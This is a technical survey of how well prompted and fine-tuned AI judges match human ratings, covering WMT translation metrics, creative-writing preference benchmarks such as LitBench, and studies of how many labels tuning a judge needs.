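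How a model is prompted also seems to matter. GEMBA-v2 scored higher at the segment level than GPT-4.1 did with the organisers' simple prompt, although GEMBA-v2 ran on a smaller model from the same family.

Lavie and colleagues called the strength of the older measures surprising and looked for causes. They replaced soft pairwise accuracy with an ordinary count of correctly ordered system pairs, but the results hardly changed. They also noted that 2025 differed from earlier years in its difficult texts, longer and fewer segments, and wider range of languages. They concluded that the result needs further analysis.

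The quality of the human references varied by language pair. In some pairs, people rated the reference above every translation system, while in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German it ranked around the middle. In these three pairs, the system-level scores of BLEU, chrF and similar measures were about 0.15 lower, while COMET-22's was 0.04 lower. Several small prompted models scored 0.16 to 0.20 higher there. However, the pairs with good references included Estonian and Icelandic, which small models tend to handle less well than Russian, Chinese or German, so the gain may have more to do with the languages than with the references.

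Overlap measures could not be computed for the two language pairs without references. GEMBA-v2 scored 0.764 at system level and MetricX-25 scored 0.583, but their segment-level scores were nearly identical, at 0.512 and 0.514.

### Translations chosen by the metric that grades them

The translation systems caused some of the tuned judges' problems in 2025. In quality estimation re-ranking, a system writes many candidate translations and the one a judge scores highest is kept. Minimum Bayes risk decoding keeps the candidate most similar to the others according to a metric. Developers can also use a judge's score as a reward during training. All three methods favour translations that the judge overrates.

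*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reported automatic scores before the human results were ready. It warned that these scores may be biased towards systems that use re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding, and said the human ranking would replace them.

Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their system-level analysis without the systems that developers might have optimised against a metric. This left mainly general language models and public translation services. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25-Ref from 0.727 to 0.749, while chrF and GPT-4.1 barely changed. COMET-22 had trailed chrF by 0.080 and GPT-4.1 by 0.140, and these gaps shrank to 0.016 and 0.070.

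Optimisation against metrics can therefore explain most of COMET-22's lag behind chrF in ranking systems, but only about half of its lag behind GPT-4.1. The organisers did not repeat the segment-level analysis, so it remains unclear why the older measures did well there. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in training it.

A related metric may not be a safe replacement. In the same analysis, the control judge that is given only the translation rose from 0.572 to 0.684, more than COMET-22 did. Few developers would optimise against this judge, but it shares COMET's base model and was also trained on WMT ratings, so it may overrate the same translations.

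Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, encountered a more visible failure while preparing reference translations for WMT26. Ten of the language pairs had no human references, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents, using up to five prompts per model. At first, they ranked the candidates by MetricX-24 and CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank.

A language identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, in which the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For Belarusian, the metrics had chosen a translation in the wrong language for 63 of 198 documents.

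The researchers subtracted a penalty from a candidate's score when a language detection program found that it was in the wrong language. The penalty increased with the program's confidence. The new method selected no documents that the program flagged. It also used only MetricX for the main score, because MetricX had best matched human rankings of the systems on the 2025 data.

Even so, MetricX picked the translation that people preferred in only 58.3% of the 2025 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. CometKiwi and xCOMET, a relative of COMET that also marks errors, did slightly worse. In later human ratings, translations that the method had kept from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems in the contest, while those it had kept from an open model specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points worse.

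The finished references were still useful for ranking systems with chrF. On segments that also had a human reference, the chrF ranking matched human ratings about equally well with either kind of reference, with Kendall correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But GPT-5.5 had written 23% of the machine-made references, and it received the highest chrF score while ranking only eighth with human raters. Overlap measures can therefore have the same problem as tuned judges if the references come from a competing system.

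### 2026: newer prompted models take the lead

In 2026 the organisers also switched their measure of segment-level agreement to pairwise difference Pearson, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced. For pairs of translations of the same text, it correlates the difference between the judge's two scores with the difference between the human scores. Getting a large difference right counts for more than getting a small one right, and the judge does not have to predict exact ties. The change probably helps prompted models that use a coarse scale, and it means segment scores from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable.

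*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces part of the ranking from the WMT26 findings paper. The figures are averages over eight language pairs, including English to Icelandic and English to Northern Sámi. WMT (2026) encouraged entrants to cover all 21 pairs and asked those who could not to prioritise these eight.

| Judge | Type | Segment level | System level | Average |
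|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10 | Ensemble | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Tuned | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| gemba-poly | Prompted (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET XXL | Tuned | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi | Tuned | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

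Prompted judges built on new general models now led at both the system and segment levels, with a wider lead at the segment level. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol did so without reference translations. A prompted judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B did worse than the trained metric COMET-22, so the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice between prompting and tuning.

The comparison disadvantages tuned metrics, partly because COMET-22 was trained on ratings of systems that were seven or more years old, while the leading prompted models came out in 2026. WMT's planned baselines included COMET-22 but no version of MetricX. The table shows that old tuned metrics have fallen behind, but not how a recent model would perform after training on recent ratings.

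Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper as *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, so large commercial models were not the only strong entrants. Cost is one reason to look for alternatives to prompted judges, which Garland and Berger (2026) describe in *Pterodactyl* as potentially complex and expensive to develop and deploy. They entered a system designed to be cheap.

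Tencent's researchers also tested their own prompted judge, TransRubric, which lists errors against a rubric before giving a score. Using Gemini 3.6 Flash, it averaged 0.832 on the WMT26 data, only 0.002 above the organisers' entry using the same model, so the rubric added little.

A second test by the same team shows how difficult segment-level grading is for people. Ten annotators majoring in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Translation experts then revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores became the standard. On average, an annotator picked the better translation in 54.7% of pairs, and TransRubric did so in 59.9%. Three of the ten did better than TransRubric. The annotators had an advantage because the standard was built from their own scores, so their low accuracy suggests that many pairs were close.

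The team also reports that TransRubric's scores were far more stable than people's, with a typical spread of 3.3 points against 15.6. But the first figure comes from repeated runs of one judge, which can make the same mistake every time, while the second comes from the opinions of ten different people.

### Material unlike the training ratings

Fine-tuned judges can perform poorly on errors that were rare in earlier contests. In 2025, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic, or translated into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether judges could detect translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of these translations that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

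For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude 4 73%. The reference-based version of MetricX-25 reached 51%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%. GEMBA-v2, which is also prompted, reached only 29%. For Bhojpuri, one tuned judge scored 67%, ahead of Claude 4 at 61% and GPT-4.1 at 39%. The organisers worry more broadly that tuned judges learn how good translations into each language usually are, and so tend to give low scores to any translation into a low-resource language.

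Humour is a different kind of unfamiliar material, because a good translation may need to depart from the literal meaning. Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, studied 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote. In one, a man playing a wolf in a children's show introduces himself in rhyme. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 translated the second half as "I know a thing or two about piglets", which is accurate but loses the rhyme. After reading a short explanation of the joke, it wrote "and piglets? Oh, I know my stuff!", which rhymed with its first line.

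The researchers had GPT-6 Sol translate each film under six conditions, ranging from no help to a list of the famous lines with explanations and approved translations. One researcher ranked the results, and the team compared this ranking with those of several judges. A correlation of 1 means a judge's ranking matched the human one, and −1 means it was the exact reverse.

| Judge | Whole film | Famous lines only |
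|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | −0.18 | −0.67 |
| xCOMET | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| MetricX-24 | −0.31 | −0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.21 | 0.80 |

CometKiwi and MetricX nearly reversed the human ranking on the famous lines, probably because they give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source text. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this explanation, in which reference-free metrics gave higher scores to literal translations of idioms.

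Claude Sonnet 5.5 also correlated negatively with the human ranking when it graded whole films without notes, so prompting alone did not solve the problem. For the famous lines, it received an explanation of each joke and an approved translation, neither of which the tuned judges had. The researcher who ranked the translations had also approved those notes, so Sonnet was partly applying that person's standard. Sonnet's correlation fell to 0.67 without the condition in which GPT-6 Sol was given the approved translations. The exact values are uncertain because there were only six conditions per film and one human ranking. Still, among the tuned judges, xCOMET correlated negatively on the famous lines for four of the five films, and CometKiwi and MetricX did so for all five.

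## Creative writing: predicting which story readers prefer

A story can be dull without containing any errors that a rater could mark and count, as they might in a translation. Two careful readers can also prefer different stories without either being wrong. Fiction is therefore a test of whether a judge can learn from labels a standard that is hard to write down.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its stories and labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts an idea for a story, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Each example pairs two stories written for the same prompt, and the label marks the one with more upvotes. The training set has 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs of later stories.

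### Controlling for timing and length

A story that appears early has more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the later story had won. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.

The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always choosing the longer one. The researchers grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until the shorter story won as often as the longer one.

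These controls mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the control for posting time levelled off at about 65% on the test. Another small model, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the control for length, levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

The researchers also read 50 pairs of stories to see what readers rewarded. The preferred stories often had a surprising twist or a clever joke, while the others tended to be dry or confusing. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo and washes her hair.

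In the version Fein and colleagues published in 2026, a simple model that weighed 32 automatically extracted features predicted 61.2% of held-out labels. Detailed inner thoughts raised a story's score, but sustained first-person narration, the feature with the largest weight, lowered it. Many admired novels use the first person, so that penalty probably reflects the forum's taste more than a general rule of good writing.

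### Prompted and tuned judges on LitBench

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate prompted judge, at 73.1%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0%, GPT-4.1 70.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 58.1%. The researchers wrote six prompts, three of which asked the model to predict Reddit upvotes, and chose the best one for each model family using 500 pairs from the training set. None of the prompts included graded stories as examples.

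The best tuned judges reached 78%. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score each story separately. Another read both stories and answered "A" or "B". Tuning raised a small model from well below the leading prompted judges to about five percentage points above the best of them.

Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in the training examples, and its accuracy was only 70%, so the tuned judges may have learned some of its preferences as well as its reasoning.

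### New readers and machine-written stories

Fein and colleagues then tested the Llama judge on stories that language models had written. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst of each set of 64. Forty-six crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They preferred the story the judge had picked as best 56.4% of the time. According to the 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the new stories.

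This result only weakly supports the tuned judge. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, yet people agreed with the judge only slightly more often than they disagreed. With at most about 520 votes, the margin of error is more than four points, even before allowing for the small number of pairs.

However, the 56.4% is not directly comparable with the 78%, because a LitBench label combines the votes of many readers, while the new study counted each person's choice separately. If readers disagree about a pair, no judge can match all their choices.

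### WritingPreferenceBench

Tuned judges did much worse in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test WritingPreferenceBench. The test has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, and covers advertisements, product reviews and CVs as well as fiction and poetry. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed those with obvious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

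The researchers wanted the two texts to differ only in subjective quality, not in grammar, factual accuracy or length. Their length control was looser than LitBench's. The winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792.

The test included ordinary reward models, which score a text directly, and reasoning reward models, which write an assessment before choosing. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 21 judges.

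| Judge | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
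| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| AceMath-7B | Ordinary reward model | 46.8 | 53.5 |

On average, ordinary reward models scored 52.7% and prompted judges 53.9%. The paper contrasts these averages with 81.8% for reasoning reward models, but that is one model's English score. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% across both languages, and in English two of them did worse than Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

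Ying and colleagues suggest that judges of subjective writing may need to reason before they decide. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges also differ in their training data and underlying models. In a closer comparison in LitBench, reasoning lowered accuracy. OpenAI's o3, which also reasons before answering, scored below chance.

Training data explains much of the contrast with LitBench. The LitBench judges were trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test, so their 78% is an in-domain result. None of the reward models tested on WritingPreferenceBench had been trained on its annotators' choices, and one of them, AceMath, was built to assess mathematics. The reward models' near-chance scores show that general reward models transfer poorly to this kind of writing, but they don't measure how well a model would do after training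 on the annotators' labels.

The prompted judges also had less information than the annotators. The judges' instructions named creativity, style and emotional resonance, while the annotators had eight hours of training and a guideline for each genre. The guideline for scripts, for example, covers stage directions, sets and sound effects. Under the general guideline, rigid templates and out-of-place technical words such as "quantum" count as faults.

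On English scripts, 13 of the 14 prompted judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time. The percentages imply that there were only about 23 pairs of English scripts, but a failure shared by so many models suggests that they favored something the annotators did not. Giving the models the guidelines would have shown whether they needed training or just better instructions.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter. In a pilot for *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), asking which of two responses was "better" worked as a basic test of competence, but asking which was "more creative" did not.

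### Training on expert edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained judges on expert writers' edits of paragraphs by language models. The writers edited the paragraphs to remove problems such as clichés, ornate prose and needless explanation. The researchers assumed that each edited paragraph was better than the original and labeled the pair accordingly. Each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10. The best judge was a small encoder trained on both the pairs and the scores, using only 1,000 edited paragraphs.

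The researchers compared this judge with prompted models on five sets of writing preferences. Fein and colleagues later ran their best LitBench judge on the same sets. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge matched the human preference.

| Test set | Expert-edit judge | LitBench judge | o3, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: human and machine texts | 99.8 | 50.2 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
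| Art or Artifice: longer human and machine texts | 80.6 | 47.2 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| LAMP-test: expert edits | 72.6 | 47.8 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic: award-winning authors and student imitations | 67.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena: crowd votes on machine texts | 51.0 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

The expert-edit judge beat o3 by ten points on average, but its lead comes entirely from LAMP-test, which contains edits from the same collection as the training data, and Synthetic Mirror, where the judge only has to prefer human writing to machine writing. On the other three sets, o3 averaged 70.8% and the expert-edit judge 66.3%.

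The tuned judge may succeed partly by recognising machine-written text. Pangram, a commercial detector of such text, scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror and averaged 65.0% over the five sets, slightly more than o3. The experts preferred the human texts in Synthetic Mirror, so a judge that favours human writing gets those pairs right. But favouring human writing doesn't help when both texts are by people or both are by machines.

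GPT-4o had the opposite preference. It scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, so reversing its verdicts would have scored 92.5%. It could therefore distinguish the texts but usually preferred the wrong one, an error that weights learned from labels could correct. Chakrabarty and colleagues show a similar case in which a language model preferred its own version of a restaurant scene to the original by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. Adding five graded examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its average from 40.9% to 54.3%, and further examples did not help.

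Nine professional writers also took part in a test of the judge. A tuned model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts by language models. For each draft, three of the writers ranked the original, a random edit and the edit that the judge scored highest. The judge's choice had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original.

Overall, the writers agreed with the judge on 66% of comparisons. Individual writers agreed only 55% of the time when the judge's scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when the scores were more than three points apart. This is stronger support than the LitBench judge received from its crowdworkers. However, the models that made the edits had trained on the same expert edits as the judge, so the test material resembled the judge's training material.

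### Upvotes, crowd choices and expert edits

The LitBench judge scored 47.8% on expert edits, slightly below chance, even though it was trained on more than 40 times as many pairs as the expert-edit judge. Its training pairs were Reddit stories, which usually differ in plot, characters and jokes, so a judge can learn from them which ideas readers enjoy. Judging expert edits requires learning which wording experts prefer, because an edited paragraph tells much the same story as the original.

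Upvotes also depend on who reads the forum. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and note that an author's reputation and the time of posting can affect votes. A judge trained on upvotes learns to predict these readers' reactions, including any that have little to do with the writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained models against judges of creative writing and used a judge tuned on Reddit votes as its reference. For this reason, it warns that agreement with the reference would not show that human readers find the writing good.

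The LM Arena set consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors may vote based on how well an answer follows their request as well as on its prose. The expert-edit judge predicted these votes at chance level.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, did better on crowd votes with a judge based on Gemma 3 12B. They trained it on a broad mixture of preferences about general assistance, code, mathematics, safety and writing, including LitBench pairs. Its accuracy rose from 59.6% to 65.2% on the Arena votes, but only from 67.0% to 69.6% on LitBench, well short of the 78% that Fein and colleagues got by training on LitBench alone.

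These labels are therefore not interchangeable as judgments of "good writing". A literary magazine that wants a judge to follow its editors' taste would need examples of their choices, even if millions of upvotes were freely available.

### Does the gap remain in 2026?

Tuned judges still outperform prompted models in the 2026 comparisons, but those prompted models date from 2024 and 2025. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% accuracy for a tuned judge that first writes criteria suited to the request, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result appears to be for LitBench, since its comparison figures match those of Fein and colleagues.

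In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the best of four stories, so random guessing would score 25%. A tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% before training. The best prompted judge was GPT-4o, with 66.3%, followed by Grok 3, with 62.4%. A Llama model tuned on the same data scored 61.4%, below both prompted judges. A judge that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on expert edits scored 24.0%, no better than chance.

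The test labels partly reflect language models' preferences. Four models voted on the best story and people checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only where the models strongly disagreed. Language models also labeled roughly half of the 100,000 training pairs, so some of the tuned judge's lead may come from learning to predict other models' preferences.

Xia and colleagues also tested the tuned judges against annotators' rankings of 16 machine-written stories for each of about 100 story ideas. The tuned judges' favourite ranked below the other reward models' favourite less than 30% of the time. This suggests that the tuned judges predict human preferences better than other reward models do, but it doesn't show how they would compare with the newest prompted models.

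The gap may have narrowed or closed since these comparisons. In translation evaluation, prompted models released in 2026 overtook older tuned metrics. A newer model's higher score on LitBench might not mean the gap has narrowed, though, because the benchmark's test stories come from a public forum and the model may have been trained on them and on readers' reactions to them.

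## How many labels tuning needs: controlled comparisons from 2026

The tuned judges of creative writing learned from between 1,000 edited paragraphs and 100,000 pairs of stories. Those studies also used different tasks, models and kinds of label, so comparing them is a poor way to tell how much extra labels help. Several studies from the second half of 2026 give better evidence because they compared methods using the same labels and test examples.

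### Attribute comparisons and their weights

For *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. People labeled nine of the datasets, language models labeled two, and the other six are benchmarks with their own labels, some of which mark the correct answer. The 21 judges named an overall winner for each pair. They also compared the responses on each of the 87 attributes separately, in both orders, which took 182.7 million model calls.

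The researchers then predicted each judge's overall choice from its attribute comparisons:

P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Here each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers call the comparisons "perception" and the weights "prioritization".

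Nineteen judges compared two responses proposing home workout routines and split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 rated response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight rated A more insightful. The judges could split this way if they weighted the two attributes differently. Suppose each attribute counts as +1 when A has more of it and −1 when B does. A judge with a weight of 1.5 on insight and 0.5 on specificity would give A a total of 1 and a 73% chance of winning. With the two weights swapped, A's chance would be 27%.

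This pattern was common. Judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. Each judge also appears to have its own stable weights. A judge's weights matched closely when fitted on separate halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61.

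The 85.9% figure overstates how much judges agree on the attributes that matter most. It includes only comparisons in which both judges gave the same answer in both orders. When two judges disagreed on the winner, only about 10% of their comparisons of final-answer correctness met this condition, and they agreed on 66% of those. Agreement was much higher on attributes such as verbosity and level of detail, which had smaller weights on average.

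### Fine-tuning and reweighting with the same labels

Cao and colleagues compared two ways of using reference labels on four judges: fine-tuning with LoRA, and reweighting, which left the model and its attribute comparisons unchanged and fitted new weights for each dataset. The table gives accuracy on 11,765 held-out pairs, all of which had a winner.

| Judge | Untrained | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Reweighted, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
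|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

With 256 labels from each dataset, or 4,352 in total, fine-tuning changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +1.9 points, while reweighting raised it by 1.7 to 4.1 points. With all 35,156 training pairs, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.6 to 9.2 points and overtook reweighting on the three Qwen models. The smallest of these, with 4 billion parameters, then scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

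Reweighting with 32 labels per dataset made two of the four judges slightly less accurate. It still beat fine-tuning with 256 labels on three of the four, but on Llama-4-Scout only because fine-tuning had made that judge worse. In a separate experiment with nine judges and three datasets, the gains from reweighting levelled off after 128 to 256 labels.

Reweighting needs fewer labels but many more model calls. Comparing a new pair on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls. A six-attribute version takes 12 calls and kept 70% to 87% of the gain. However, the researchers chose those six attributes using all the training labels, so someone with only a few hundred labels might choose worse ones.

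### Which explanations for tuning the results support

These results support the hypothesis that an untrained judge often recognises the relevant qualities but weighs them differently from the people whose labels it should match. Reweighting changes only the weights, and it improved the average accuracy of all 21 judges. But fine-tuning did better with enough labels, so fixed weights cannot explain all of its improvement. The fine-tuned models may have become better at comparing attributes, or learned to weigh them differently for different questions. Cao and colleagues note that their experiment cannot separate these causes.

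The results partly support the hypothesis that better instructions would be enough. Writing the six most heavily weighted attributes into the prompt as a rubric raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points, while fitting weights for the same six raised it by 2.5 to 4.8. The rubric named the criteria but included no guidance on how to trade one off against another. On the largest Qwen model, the two methods performed equally well.

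Some of the gain probably comes simply from the reweighting formula always picking a winner. Without it, judges could declare a tie or give an unreadable answer, and neither would match a label that named a winner. On pairs of summaries, Qwen3.5-4B scored 33.7% before reweighting, well below the 50% expected by chance, and 61.1% after.

Reweighting cannot give a judge knowledge it lacks, and it can discard knowledge the judge already has. For a mathematics problem, a weighted sum of impressions is a poor substitute for checking the answer. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, reweighting lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. Kimi-K3, one of the strongest judges, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%.

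The largest gain was on RM-Bench, where average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 94.4%. The researchers used only the RM-Bench pairs in which the preferred response was plain and the other was longer and more heavily formatted, so learning to prefer plain responses was nearly enough to score well. Without RM-Bench, the average gain across the 21 judges falls from 5.5 points to 4.0.

### A prompted model in place of 24 papers' classifiers

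Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers*, tested how often a prompt could replace a trained model. They took 24 papers from language-processing conferences and replaced each paper's predictor with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option. Some tasks involved judging, such as deciding whether a summary is factual, whether a chatbot refused a request, or how good a student's essay is. Others were ordinary classification, such as identifying the topic of a scientific abstract.

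The researchers wrote Jev's questions from each paper's label definitions and used that paper's test data and measure of success. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a shortfall of up to half a point as a match. These included all 8 test sets where the original method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. The researchers deliberately included many difficult tasks, so these proportions do not apply to classification in general. Models of the same type from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft gave broadly similar results.

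Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and the researchers attributed 18 of these shortfalls to labeling conventions that the labels' names did not reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. Jev applied the label based on its literal meaning and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators assigned it to 150. A language model drafted these explanations and one of the researchers checked them, so the count of 18 is approximate.

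Writing down the unstated conventions solved only part of the problem. An automatic search for better questions had produced some sentences that stated conventions, and adding just those sentences raised scores by 2.5 points after calibration. The complete set of improved questions, together with a small model fitted to their answers, added 14.4 points. This fits the hypothesis that some standards are easier to show through examples than to state, although the larger gain also reflects better use of Jev's probabilities.

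### Closing the gap with about 500 labels

Šuppa and Kopčan then tested what labels could add in 13 configurations where the prompted model had fallen short. They measured the share of the gap that each method closed:

gap closed = (new score − prompted score) / (paper's score − prompted score).

If the prompted model scores 60 and the paper's method scores 80, a third method that scores 75 closes 75% of the gap between them. The paper's method usually had many more training labels.

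Calibration, the simplest method, kept the original question and adjusted Jev's probabilities, for example by raising the probability of a label Jev assigned too rarely.

To optimise the questions, a language model wrote alternatives and Jev answered them for 400 labelled examples. A logistic regression, which fits weights much as *JudgeProfile* does, then predicted each label from the answers. In each of four rounds, the language model received the best questions and the worst mistakes and proposed 20 more variants. A final question could draw on several of these variants and include labelled examples similar to the text being classified.

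The other two methods trained a model's weights. One fine-tuned RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large, encoders with fewer than half a billion parameters. The other used LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The table gives medians over the 13 configurations, except for the two dollar figures, which are medians over eight of them.

| Method | Training labels | Validation labels | Cost of building it | Gap closed | Configurations that matched the paper |
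|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 400 | None | $0.04 | 23% | 0 |
| Optimised questions | 500 | 376–1,000 | $1.66 | 72% | 3 |
| Small encoder | 500 | 376–1,000 | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 500 | 376–1,000 | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 |

A large share of the labels are used for validation. Counting these, the last three methods used between 876 and 1,500 labels per task. Paying people to grade that many examples would normally cost far more than the computing.

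LoRA's lead over the encoder may be partly due to its much larger model. A fairer comparison is with Qwen3.8-27B answering the optimised questions with its weights unchanged. LoRA was significantly more accurate on eight of the 13 configurations and significantly less accurate on none. The search had tailored those questions to Jev, which puts the unmodified Qwen at some disadvantage, but training the weights still seems to get more out of the same labels.

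The researchers developed their question search on eight of the configurations and saw the test scores while doing so. They therefore added the other five by a fixed rule after finishing the search. The optimised questions closed a median of 72% of the gap on those five as well, ranging from 33% to 106%.

Three of the 13 configurations come from DREsS, a collection of essays by English learners that people scored for content, organization and language. These three are the closest to the work of a judge. The table gives weighted kappa, multiplied by 100, on 401 essays.

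| Quality scored | Prompted | Calibrated | Optimised questions | Small encoder | LoRA | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 22.5 | 32.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Organization | 35.2 | 42.6 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 77.1 |
| Language | 4.4 | 18.4 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

Without labels, Jev's language scores were almost unrelated to the human scores. Calibration helped only a little, so overly harsh or generous scoring explains only part of the mismatch. The encoder did about as well as a model more than 50 times its size, with no statistically significant differences between them. The original paper's results come from a different split of the essays, so they are only a rough guide.

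Fewer labels may be enough to refit the logistic regression once the optimised questions have been chosen. Refitting on 100 labels closed 61% of the gap, compared with 75% for 400 labels, but the search had used the full set of labels to find those questions. On the seven configurations whose questions did not include labelled examples, refitting on 100 labels closed only 10% of the gap.

### Why 500 labels helped more than 4,352

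Fine-tuning on 4,352 labels barely helped the judges in *JudgeProfile*, while LoRA with 500 training labels nearly matched the published methods in the 24-paper study. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. In each configuration of the 24-paper study, annotators applied a single set of definitions. The preference datasets in *JudgeProfile* had different standards, some of which conflicted. For instance, Nectar's labels, which come from language models, tend to favour longer responses, while those in PPE Best-of-K tend to favour shorter ones.

 

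A preference label also carries little information because it records which of two long responses won but not why. Disagreement among graders limits how much training can help, and even with all 35,156 labels the fine-tuned judges reached only 68% to 76%. The number of labels needed for one task is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another. A developer can learn more by training on 100, 200 and 400 labels from the task itself and checking whether the validation score is still rising.

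### Adjusting a judge without changing its weights

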